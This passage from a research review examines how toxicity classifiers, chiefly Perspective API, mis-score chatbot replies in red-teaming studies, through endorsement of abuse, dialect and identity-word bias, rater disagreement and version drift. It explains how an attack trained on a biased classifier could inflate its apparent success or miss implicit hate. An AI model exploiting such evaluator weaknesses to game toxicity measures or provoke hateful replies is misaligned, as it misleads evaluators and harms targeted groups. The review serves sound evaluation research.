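Such replies can make a classifier's recall much lower than it is in tests on openly abusive text. If 50 replies are openly abusive and another 50 endorse abuse, a classifier that catches 40 of the openly abusive replies and none of the endorsements has a recall of 80% on the first group but only 40% overall. An attacker trained on its scores would get no reward for provoking endorsements, so training would not teach it to provoke them.

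In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers label 2,000 Reddit threads to which DialoGPT and GPT-3 had added replies. Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of inoffensive ones. Both models were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. Only six of DialoGPT's 179 offensive replies contained profanity, so a classifier that relies on swear words would miss nearly all of them. The best classifier the team trained on these conversations reached an F1 of 0.49 on DialoGPT's replies, compared with 0.71 on all messages.

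In a separate test, two annotators judged replies to 250 offensive threads, and a third resolved their disagreements. They rated 13.6% of BlenderBot's replies offensive, against 26.0% of DialoGPT's. But 26.0% of BlenderBot's replies agreed with the offensive comment, against 21.2% of DialoGPT's. Only the difference in offensiveness is too large to be chance.

The same figures show that the annotators judged at least 12.4% of BlenderBot's replies inoffensive even though those replies agreed with an offensive comment. One such reply agreed with a crude attack on a basketball player, but said only that the player was great and "flops a lot".

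*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* calls this tendency to agree the "yea-sayer" effect and tests for it with 510 insulting statements about social groups. It used three automatic methods to measure how often DialoGPT agreed. Sentiment analysis classed 76% of the replies as agreement, a safety classifier that took the conversation as input classed 72%, and a method that looked for negations classed only 4%. Over half of the replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree, but the negation method counted them as disagreement because they contained "don't".

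Three of the researchers then labelled 75 replies by hand. They mostly agreed on which replies affirmed the insult, but all three thought affirmation was a poor measure of whether a reply was appropriate. A reply that expresses confusion, for example, doesn't endorse an insult but may still be a bad answer to one. For a more complete test, the researchers recommend showing people the conversation and asking whether the reply would be acceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger.

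### Showing raters the conversation

The effect of context depends on the texts. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the preceding comment and the discussion's title. The groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it, a split that could easily be chance. Two groups would also disagree about some comments even if both saw the same thing. In a larger experiment, raters labelled 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 1.5% of another 10,000 with it, a difference too large to be chance.

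*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on 10,000 news comments and found the opposite trend. With context, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. The researchers describe this as consistent with their 2020 study, although the share of toxic comments rose with context in that study. Some of the changes must be noise. If 5% of people would call a comment toxic, the paper's panels of ten and five raters would record different shares about half the time even if context had no effect. The yes-or-no labels were much steadier, with 94.7% unchanged.

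Context had a larger effect on tweets. Menini and colleagues (2021) had the same pool of annotators label 8,000 tweets with and without the preceding messages. According to *Graphically Speaking* (2025), the share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when context was available. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examined the 12% of tweets whose majority label changed. Of these labels, 81% went from toxic to non-toxic, often because the conversation showed that the swearing was only for emphasis. One of the researchers judged that context was needed in only 55% of the cases and had apparently misled the annotators in another 10%.

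Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, report that judgments changed for "most comments" when annotators saw the preceding comment, but the paper's figures imply a change for about 38%. That is still far more than in the other studies, partly because the researchers used hate words to find the conversations and offered three labels (hate, counter-speech and neutral). Without the preceding comment, annotators gave a different label to 43% of the comments they called hateful in context, and they called 19% of the counter-speech hateful.

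Raters who see the provocation before a reply will probably add more toxic labels than they remove. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that tweets' labels changed from non-toxic to toxic most often when the preceding message was hostile, and many triggers are hostile. But a chatbot that repeats an insult to reject it would look less toxic in context, so the size of the effect is hard to predict for any particular attack.

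### Votes, majorities and thresholds

Human ratings can expose an obvious error, such as the toxic beer review, but they can't give every reply one correct label because raters disagree with each other. Welbl and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In Baheti and colleagues' Reddit study, alpha for offensiveness was 0.45 on human messages and 0.32 on chatbot replies, which were more often incoherent.

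Some disagreements come from vague instructions. The annotators for the detoxification study were unsure how to rate satire, neutral reports of crime, quotations of toxic text and rudeness towards Nazis. A clear rule could settle these cases, but only by choosing a definition of toxicity. Other disagreements come from differences in what people find offensive, which adding raters would measure but not remove.

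Most studies turn the votes into a single label, and the rule they choose can matter a great deal. Si and colleagues used a majority of three raters to check the classifiers in the ToxicBuddy study, while Baheti and colleagues counted a message as offensive if two of five workers did. If raters vote independently, the chance that a reply counts as offensive is:

| People who would object | 2 of 3 votes | 2 of 5 votes | 3 of 5 votes |
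|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 22% | 47% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 81% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 97% | 84% |

A reply that 30% of people find offensive is about three times as likely to count as offensive when the rule requires at least two of five raters to say so as when it requires at least three. Changing the rule would therefore change a classifier's measured precision, even if the replies and the classifier's scores stayed the same.

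Keeping the distribution of votes avoids this. A study can then report both how many replies most raters found toxic and how often an average rater objected. The distribution also preserves changes that a majority label hides, such as the many small shifts Xenos and colleagues found when raters saw the context. They also cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on the share of toxic votes outperformed those trained on majority labels.

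Reporting agreement helps readers judge the labels only if they know how the researchers selected the raters. Yu and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate their annotators' competence, and repeatedly discarded all labels from the least competent one until alpha, a measure of agreement, reached 0.6. Part of the resulting agreement therefore comes from this rule. The rule may have removed careless work, but it could also have removed people with unusual but sincere opinions.

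### Consistent and cheap, but not always right

Researchers have practical reasons to prefer a classifier. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) chose Perspective partly for its "capacity for automated, consistent evaluation of large datasets". Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective was free and returned a score in about a tenth of a second. Classifiers also spare people unpleasant work. In a survey of the detoxification study's annotators, 62% said at some point that the task harmed their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

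However, a classifier's consistency can make its errors worse. Careless mistakes by different raters partly cancel out over many replies, but a classifier that flags "spiciness" as toxic will probably do so every time. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used Perspective as its ground truth, lists this choice as a limitation and says that an ideal evaluation would use several classifiers and human annotation.

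Language models are a newer alternative that can read a whole conversation and follow a detailed definition. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used them instead of Perspective to rate posts on X and found a reasonably strong correlation with human ratings. They are not necessarily better than a specialised classifier. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), GPT-4o reached 75% accuracy on toxicity, a much smaller BERT model trained for the task reached 76%, and Perspective did no better than chance.

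More recent models make systematic errors too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared Claude Haiku 5.5's ratings with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku also flagged a sentence recommending that "you" read an article, but not the same sentence with "they".

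Haiku's tendency to flag comments containing "you" as toxic produced a false trend. Replies deeper in a discussion address other people more often, so toxicity appeared to rise with depth in Haiku's labels, although it fell slightly in the crowd raters' labels. Showing Haiku the preceding comment increased the distortion. All seven language models in the study flagged news comments containing "you" too often, but Haiku did not do this on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, the closest material to chatbot attacks.

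Yue and Vance propose using a model's scores to choose which texts people label, then using those labels to correct the model's estimates. Because the selection probabilities are known, the corrected estimate of a trend is unbiased even if the model is badly wrong. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend in more than a million comments.

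## Dialect and identity words counted as toxicity

Haiku's trouble with the word "you" is an example of a classifier treating a harmless feature of a text as a sign of toxicity. Researchers have studied this error most closely in African American English and in words that name minority groups, both of which toxicity classifiers often score too high. An attack trained on such a classifier can therefore raise its success rate by getting a chatbot to use dialect or name a minority group, even if the replies aren't hostile.

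### Tweets in African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among Black Americans but not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. For the first, its creators searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, and crowdworkers labelled about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. For the second, crowdworkers labelled about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

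Twitter accounts don't usually state the user's race, so Sap's team estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. They used an existing model that had linked the words in 60 million geolocated tweets to census data on race and ethnicity. The model's estimate that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the "offensive" label in the first collection (0.42) and the "abusive" label in the second (0.35).

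These correlations don't prove bias, because the way the creators gathered the tweets may have brought in more hostile tweets in one dialect than in the other. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on each collection and compared its false positive rates on tweets it had not seen:

| Training data | Label wrongly given | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
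| First collection | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Some of these mistakes confuse one kind of toxicity with another, because tweets that crowdworkers labelled as hate speech also count as "not offensive". But the real gap could be wider than the table shows. If crowdworkers wrongly labelled a harmless tweet in dialect as offensive, the classifier's matching label counts as correct.

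Overall accuracy hid the problem, because the first classifier correctly labeled 94.3% of the tweets in African American English, compared with 87.5% of the White-aligned ones. Its false "offensive" labels were part of the remaining 5.7%, so at most about 12% of the tweets in African American English had a correct label other than "offensive". The classifier could therefore score well on this group by labeling nearly every tweet offensive.

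The researchers also ran the first classifier on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race. It labelled 20.0% of tweets by Black authors offensive, compared with 13.5% of tweets by White authors. This test doesn't depend on the dialect estimate, but it assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

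Perspective API made similar errors. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave 95% to an African American English equivalent that replaces "him" with a phrase containing a mild swear word. A friendly greeting scored 7% in general American English and 90% in a version with a reclaimed slur.

The evidence about Perspective's scores on ordinary tweets is weaker. In December 2018, its scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets from a general collection. Their correlation with Black authorship in the survey participants' tweets was 0.04. Perspective evidently misjudged certain expressions very badly, but these correlations do not measure how often it wrongly flagged harmless tweets.

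### What raters know and believe

Sap and colleagues then tested whether crowdworkers would judge tweets differently if they knew the dialect. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions, with different workers each time. For the tweets in African American English, the percentages of "yes" answers were:

| Information given to workers | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
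|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the ratings of offensiveness to anyone, but only the author's likely race significantly reduced the ratings of offensiveness to the workers themselves. However, the instructions for the second and third conditions also stated that certain words are usually harmless in African American English, and gave two examples. Some workers may have followed this hint. About three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

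A later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). But for posts in African American English, none of the beliefs was significantly related to how offensive people found the posts, and racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating them as racist. Black and White raters did not differ significantly either.

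In a second experiment, 173 raters judged 571 posts, some of which contained vulgar words. Conservative raters and those with traditional values found posts in African American English somewhat more offensive. The two experiments are stronger evidence that raters' beliefs lead them to miss racism than that these beliefs lead them to penalise dialect.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings from people low in racist beliefs. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the researchers called this part of the work a pilot. Because Jigsaw never documented who labelled Perspective's training data, outsiders can't check whether the annotators' beliefs caused such a pattern.

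Human raters may therefore share the biases of the classifier they are checking. Raters who find dialect offensive could confirm the classifier's false positives, and raters who tolerate racism could overlook the same racist text it missed.

One remedy is to recruit raters who know the dialect. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), African American annotators fluent in the dialect labelled the emotions in tweets with many dialect features. Measured against their labels, the emotion classifier SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 60% of cases for the dialect, compared with 25% for general American English. Models based on GPT and BERT also had more than twice the false positive rate on dialect. The study covers anger rather than toxicity, but it shows that a dialect bias can appear even when speakers of the dialect provide the reference labels.

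### Why "I am a gay man" scored high

A classifier can also penalise a text for mentioning a group, whoever wrote it. An early Jigsaw classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, as Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. The classifier had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the share was similar in the training data, the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic was

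0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

A classifier could therefore improve its accuracy on these comments by treating the word itself as toxic.

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding to the training data 4,620 presumably harmless Wikipedia passages that contained the affected words. They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting different identity words into the same templates. The probability that a random toxic sentence outscored a random harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, with almost no change on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement came from better balance rather than extra data. The improvement was modest, though, and the templates were much simpler than real conversation.

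Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found that the problem persisted in commercial moderation services in 2024. They tested Perspective and services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft with pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they named a minority or a majority group. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores on every service. The average increase for "gay" was 0.24, enough to push a sentence that would otherwise score 0.3 past a threshold of 0.5. Words for Latin Americans, however, usually scored slightly lower than words for White people.

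### Recent audits of other texts and languages

The same audit measured how often each service wrongly flagged harmless texts and missed hateful ones. Perspective's error rates varied enormously between test sets:

| Test set | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (longer comments, published by Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain (short posts, explicit hate) | 42.3% | 20.6% |
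| Social Bias Inference Corpus (implied stereotypes) | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly implicit hate) | 1.2% | 75.4% |

All five services flagged more than 40% of the harmless HateXplain posts. To find out why, two of the researchers read a sample of the services' mistakes on HateXplain and ToxiGen. They attributed only 5% of Perspective's false positives to dialect and 6% to identity words in neutral sentences. Slurs in harmless contexts accounted for 23%, and factual or descriptive statements for 16%. Dialect can cause extreme errors on individual sentences without being the main source of errors in a whole collection. The researchers also judged 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful, so the 42.3% is probably somewhat too high.

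Some of Perspective's errors depended on the language. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English translations. The German versions typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times more tweets using the German scores than the English ones.

Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations, which suggests that machine translation did not soften the insults. Nogara and colleagues also got similar results when they translated Italian tweets into German and English. Even German Wikipedia summaries scored higher than English ones. More than 10% of the German scores were one of a few exact values, which points to a technical fault in the model. An attack could therefore appear more successful in German than in English even if the replies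 meant the same thing.

Bias can also make a classifier score abuse too low. In their critique of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Language models used as judges may do better, but the evidence is limited. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three small models on ToxiGen statements converted by software into 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. The models' accuracy differed between a dialect and the standard language by less than four percentage points on average, which the researchers reported as a dialect consistency of 96%. But the models matched the human toxicity ratings only 49% of the time.

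This measure of consistency could also miss a bias against dialect. Suppose a judge flags ten more harmless statements when they are in dialect, but also flags ten more toxic ones. Its accuracy stays the same, but its false positive rate rises. Testing for the bias that matters in attack studies would require separate false positive rates for the standard language and each dialect.

### How a biased score could inflate an attack

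The closest experimental evidence comes from attempts to make language models less toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. All four relied on Jigsaw's labelled comments, either to train the model on harmless text or to steer it away from text that another model rated toxic.

The researchers then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Detoxification with PPLM, which Welbl and colleagues also tested, doubled perplexity on tweets in White-aligned English but quadrupled it on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The researchers also compared pairs of tweets that had the same meaning, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. This ratio rose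 to almost 400 as they increased the strength of another detoxification method, GeDi. Crowdworkers also found that detoxification reduced the quality of GPT-2's continuations more when the prompt was in African American English.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues explain that the methods pushed GPT-2 away from dialect and identity words because the labels associated both with toxicity. They expected other ways of controlling a model's output to have the same bias, including prompts like those of Wallace and colleagues. An attack trained to raise a toxicity score should instead push the target chatbot towards both. The attacker would earn a higher reward for harmless replies that contain dialect or identity words, and a judge with the same bias would count those replies as successes.

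Suppose that a chatbot gives two kinds of replies and that 5% of each kind are truly toxic. Plain replies contain no identity words, while the others mention a minority group. As in the first worked example, the classifier catches 80% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 4% of harmless plain ones, but it wrongly flags 20% of harmless replies with identity words. For 1,000 replies of each kind, the results would be:

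| | Plain replies | Replies with identity words |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 50 | 50 |
| Toxic and flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless but flagged | 38 | 190 |
| Observed success rate | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Precision | 51% | 17% |

If 10% of the replies mention a minority group, the observed success rate is 9.3%. If the attacker learns to ask about minority groups until 90% of the replies mention one, the observed rate rises to 21.5%. The attack appears more than twice as effective, but the true rate of toxic replies is still 5%. With replies that mention no minority group, the attacker would have to raise the true rate to 23% to reach the same observed rate.

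Correcting for the classifier's average error rates would not solve this problem. On the original mix of replies, the false positive rate is 5.6%. A researcher who measured it before training and used it to correct the final result would get

(21.5 − 5.6) / (80 − 5.6) ≈ 21%

instead of the true 5%. The correction works only if the researcher uses the false positive rate for the new mix or corrects each kind of reply separately.

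The claim that this happens in real chatbot attacks is an inference, because the audits tested classifiers on ready-made texts, and the attack experiments on DialoGPT, BlenderBot, Gopher and Llama 2 did not report separate false positive rates for replies with dialect or identity words. The size of the effect is therefore unknown. It also depends on how often an attack can get the target to use such language.

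*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often give higher scores to other varieties of English. Chatbots trained in this way will probably seldom write in the dialect unless a trigger prompts them to.

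Identity words are a more likely problem, because replies to any question about a minority group can contain them. Wallace and colleagues read GPT-2's replies to their trigger and labelled about a fifth as racial but not offensive. A classifier that flagged half of those as toxic would have raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

Researchers could check published attack results for this effect. They could replace each minority identity word in the flagged replies with a word for a majority group, rescore the replies, and measure what share fall below the threshold. If that share grew during training, the attacker had probably learned to exploit the bias. Some sentences are hateful only because of the group they name, so people would still have to read the replies that fell below the threshold.

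### Hateful replies that score low

Classifiers also make the opposite error of missing hateful text, which makes attacks look less successful than they are. Implicit hate expresses contempt without slurs or open insults, for example by linking a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found that the words that contributed most to its misses included positive ones such as "lucky", "protect" and "greatest".

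Suppose that one attack gets a chatbot to express implicit hate in 20% of its replies. With Perspective's error rates on ToxiGen, the observed success rate would be

0.246 × 20% + 0.012 × 80% ≈ 5.9%

A second attack draws no hateful replies, but a tenth of its replies resemble the harmless posts in HateXplain. If Perspective flags 42.3% of that tenth and 1.2% of the rest, the observed rate is 5.3%. This attack would look almost as successful as the first, which produces hate in one reply out of five. Both test sets contain unusually difficult texts, so Perspective may make fewer errors on real replies.

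An attacker trained on Perspective's score would get little reward for provoking implicit hate, as with replies that endorse abuse. A classifier trained on implicit hate would give a higher reward for provoking it, but could add its own false positives, like the ToxiGen classifier's high score for Llama 2's answer about cats.

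## Perspective API's changing scores and its closure

Each error rate in the audits above describes a classifier as it was when tested. Jigsaw repeatedly retrained Perspective API, partly to correct weaknesses and biases like these, and each retraining could change a text's score. In a 2021 press release, Jigsaw's chief executive, Jared Cohen, said the company was committed to continuously retraining its models. Users couldn't choose a version or find out which one had produced a score. Attack success rates from different dates are therefore hard to compare, and after Perspective closes nobody will be able to reproduce them.

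### The same 100,000 sentences, scored twice

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the drift by rescoring texts that Perspective had scored before. It began with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation. The published scores date from before September 2020. Pozzobon's team rescored these texts in February 2023 and counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

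About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%. The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19 for prompts and from 0.38 to 0.28 for continuations.

A stricter threshold would have made the results less stable, as the scores for whole sentences show:

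| Score | Sentences before September 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of sentences that scored at least 0.5 fell by half, but the number that scored at least 0.75 fell by 79%.

Some of the changes were clearly improvements. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods being invertebrates dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. The scores that rose most were for prompts with unusual compound swear words, and one of these prompts went from 0.11 to 0.89. The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that became non-toxic, so Jigsaw may have reduced the bias against identity words. However, these are the most extreme or visible cases, and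 Pozzobon and colleagues had no human labels for the other prompts, so they could measure how far the scores moved but not how much more accurate they became.

### New rankings from old outputs

In April 2023, the same team rescored the saved outputs of 37 models from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark launched five months earlier. HELM gives each model the same 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, collects five continuations per prompt and reports the share that Perspective rates as toxic. Older models keep their original scores when new models are added, so a single ranking can mix scores from several versions of Perspective.

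Rescoring changed the toxic share for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0% and moved from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic). OpenAI's text-davinci-002 lost three places although its share stayed at 10.1%. The changes in rank make the drift look larger than it was, because only 1.1 percentage points separated 23rd place from 34th after the rescoring. The outputs were identical, so the changes came from the classifier.

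Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of several detoxification methods. For UDDIA, a method published in late 2022, they took the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt. The average of these scores fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop.

UDDIA's creators took the results for competing methods from a 2021 paper instead of rescoring their outputs. Since newer versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, this would tend to make the newer method look better. When all the outputs were rescored, UDDIA did look worse relative to its competitors on the average maximum score. In attack research, the same drift would put the newer study at a disadvantage, because lower scores make an attack look less effective.

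### Two attack rates from identical replies

A fixed threshold can turn a modest change in scores into a large change in the attack success rate. Take 1,000 saved replies and a threshold of 0.5. After retraining, the classifier scores each of them 0.1 lower, which is the average fall for the continuations in RealToxicityPrompts:

| Original score | New score | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Below 0.3 | 880 |
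| 0.4 to 0.49 | 0.3 to 0.39 | 40 |
| 0.5 to 0.59 | 0.4 to 0.49 | 50 |
| 0.6 or higher | 0.5 or higher | 30 |

The original scores give 80 successes (8%), and the new ones give 30 (3%). If a later study reports 5% for its own attack and copies the 8% for the older one, the new attack appears weaker, although it would be stronger, at 5% against 3%, if both sets of replies were scored on the same day.

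Real drift is less regular than this, since some scores rise while others fall. An attack that succeeded because of scoring mistakes Jigsaw later corrected would lose more of its successes than an attack that provoked plain insults. Subtracting a fixed amount from every old success rate therefore can't make old and new rates comparable.

Even studies that use the same version of Perspective may record different scores. Pozzobon and colleagues note that RealToxicityPrompts uses the score for the whole text, while HELM uses the score for the first section that Perspective identifies.

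Drift has a further effect when the classifier scores the prompts as well as the outputs. Many studies that use RealToxicityPrompts keep the published prompt scores and score only the new continuations. Pozzobon's team tested this practice on outputs from five language models. Rescoring only the continuations made the models look less toxic. When the team rescored the prompts too, the models looked more toxic again, mostly on the toxic prompts but also on the non-toxic ones.

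When prompts move from the toxic group to the non-toxic group, the average toxicity of the continuations can rise in both groups even if no continuation changes, because the prompts that move are mild for toxic prompts but harsh for non-toxic ones. Suppose two toxic prompts lead to continuations that score 0.8 and 0.4, and a non-toxic prompt leads to one that scores 0.2. The group averages are 0.6 and 0.2. Moving the prompt with the 0.4 continuation to the non-toxic group raises the averages to 0.8 and 0.3.

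ToxicBuddy's success rule similarly depends on both scores, requiring a trigger that scores below 0.5 and a reply that scores 0.5 or above. Lower scores disqualify some replies but also admit some triggers previously too toxic to count. When Si and colleagues sent forum posts from /pol/ to BlenderBot, 5.21% of the exchanges met the rule, and another 3.17% had a toxic reply to a toxic post. If retraining halved the number of toxic replies in both groups, rescoring only the replies would give a rate of 2.6%. If half of the toxic posts in the second group also fell below the threshold, the correct rate would be 3.4%.

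### Drift within a study and between studies

If Jigsaw retrains Perspective after researchers build an attack but before they judge it, the attack is optimised against one version of the classifier and judged by another. Replies that scored high because of a mistake in the old version may no longer count as successes. The researchers might then conclude that their attack failed to generalise, although only the classifier changed.

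The retrained version is a weak substitute for a held-out judge because it probably shares much of its training data with the old one and so may repeat many of the same mistakes. If the attack's success rate falls, retraining may have corrected errors that the attack exploited, or it may have lowered scores in general. Rescoring replies to ordinary messages at the same time would help to distinguish the two. If the share of replies judged toxic fell much further for the attack than for ordinary replies with similar original scores, the attack had probably relied on errors that Jigsaw had since corrected.

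If each team scored all its replies with one version of Perspective API, drift between two papers does not affect the comparisons within either paper. The differences between ToxicBuddy's trigger sets would then remain valid. Drift becomes a problem when someone compares one of ToxicBuddy's rates with a rate from another year.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the outputs, their scores and the date of scoring, and rescoring older outputs before comparing them with new ones. For benchmarks that keep growing, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set of texts whenever a new model is added. An attack study could score a control set on the first and last days of its experiment. Any difference in the scores would show that the classifier had changed, although a small control set could miss a change that affected only other kinds of text.

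It is still unclear how much published attack success rates have drifted. Pozzobon and colleagues did not rescore any chatbot attacks. In 2026, Hartmann and colleagues scored a much larger collection of texts, which included two datasets of chatbot conversations, DiaSafety and ToxicChat, but not the replies from ToxicBuddy or the trigger tests on DialoGPT. Since UDDIA's scores changed within months, the Perspective scores in those 2022 attack studies have probably changed too. The HELM results suggest the effect could range from nothing to a sizeable share of the reported rate.

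### One tool for labels and grades

The literature survey by Hartmann and colleagues indicates how much research depends on Perspective. Of the 241 papers they found, 61 used it to evaluate language models, a category that includes benchmarks and audits as well as attacks. Another 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, 50 used it to study online discussions, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques. The true total is probably higher, because the researchers could not obtain 57 papers they wanted to check, and their database search missed 12 papers that they later found by following citations.

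Hartmann and colleagues argue that much of the research using Perspective is circular. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, then tested the resulting models against Perspective's scores or against benchmarks labelled with them. They also used Perspective to grade text generators built with its labels. A model that has learned Perspective's mistakes does well on these tests because the scores and labels used to judge it contain the same mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues therefore propose that the same tool should not both label training data and grade the models built from it.

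ToxicBuddy broke this rule on the attacking side by using Perspective both to choose its training examples and to count its successes. But Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on a reading of the literature and did not measure the effect, so it does not establish how much a given result is inflated. In the DialoGPT experiments, using Perspective to choose attack sentences did not detectably raise the replies' Perspective scores, so breaking the rule is better treated as a reason to check a result than to reject it.

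Hartmann and colleagues also note that Jigsaw's published documentation omits Perspective's 501-character limit, roughly 80 to 90 English words. The limit hardly matters for the short replies of DialoGPT and BlenderBot, but current chatbots often write several paragraphs. If a reply starts with 100 polite words and then turns abusive, the score reflects only the polite part.

Researchers could split long replies into sections and use the highest score, but this would increase false positives, just as taking the highest score from several replies does. Success rates for long and short replies would then no longer be comparable.

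### What remains checkable after 2026

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another service. It stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Until Perspective closes, researchers who already have access can rescore saved replies, but the scores will come from the current version, not the one that produced the published rates.

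Hartmann and colleagues write that the closure makes benchmarks based on Perspective irreproducible. That is true of the exact numbers. Pozzobon and colleagues use a broader definition, which distinguishes between reproducing a study's values, its findings and its conclusions. For an attack study, the value might be a success rate of 8.27%, the finding that one attack beats another, and the conclusion that harmless-looking messages can provoke toxic replies. Another judge can still test findings and conclusions if the right material survives:

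| What the researchers saved | What others can still check |
|---|---|
| Triggers, replies and Perspective scores | The success rate under a new judge, the effect of other thresholds, and Perspective's errors on these replies |
| Triggers and replies | The success rate under a new judge |
| Triggers only | The success rate on newly generated replies, if the target chatbot is still available |
| Success rates only | Whether the published figures are consistent with each other |

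The first case is the most useful, because people can label a sample of the replies and estimate how many of the original successes were real. Pozzobon's team made this possible for its own material by publishing Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges* dataset. It includes HELM's prompts and continuations with the new scores, along with the original statistics.

Rebuilding an attack is harder than rescoring the replies it produced. Training ToxicBuddy as its creators did requires Perspective's scores for the forum posts and the chatbots' replies. If nobody saved those scores, researchers would have to select the training examples with another classifier, which would result in a different attack. Outsiders also can't generate new replies from a chatbot that its developer never released, such as DeepMind's version of Gopher.

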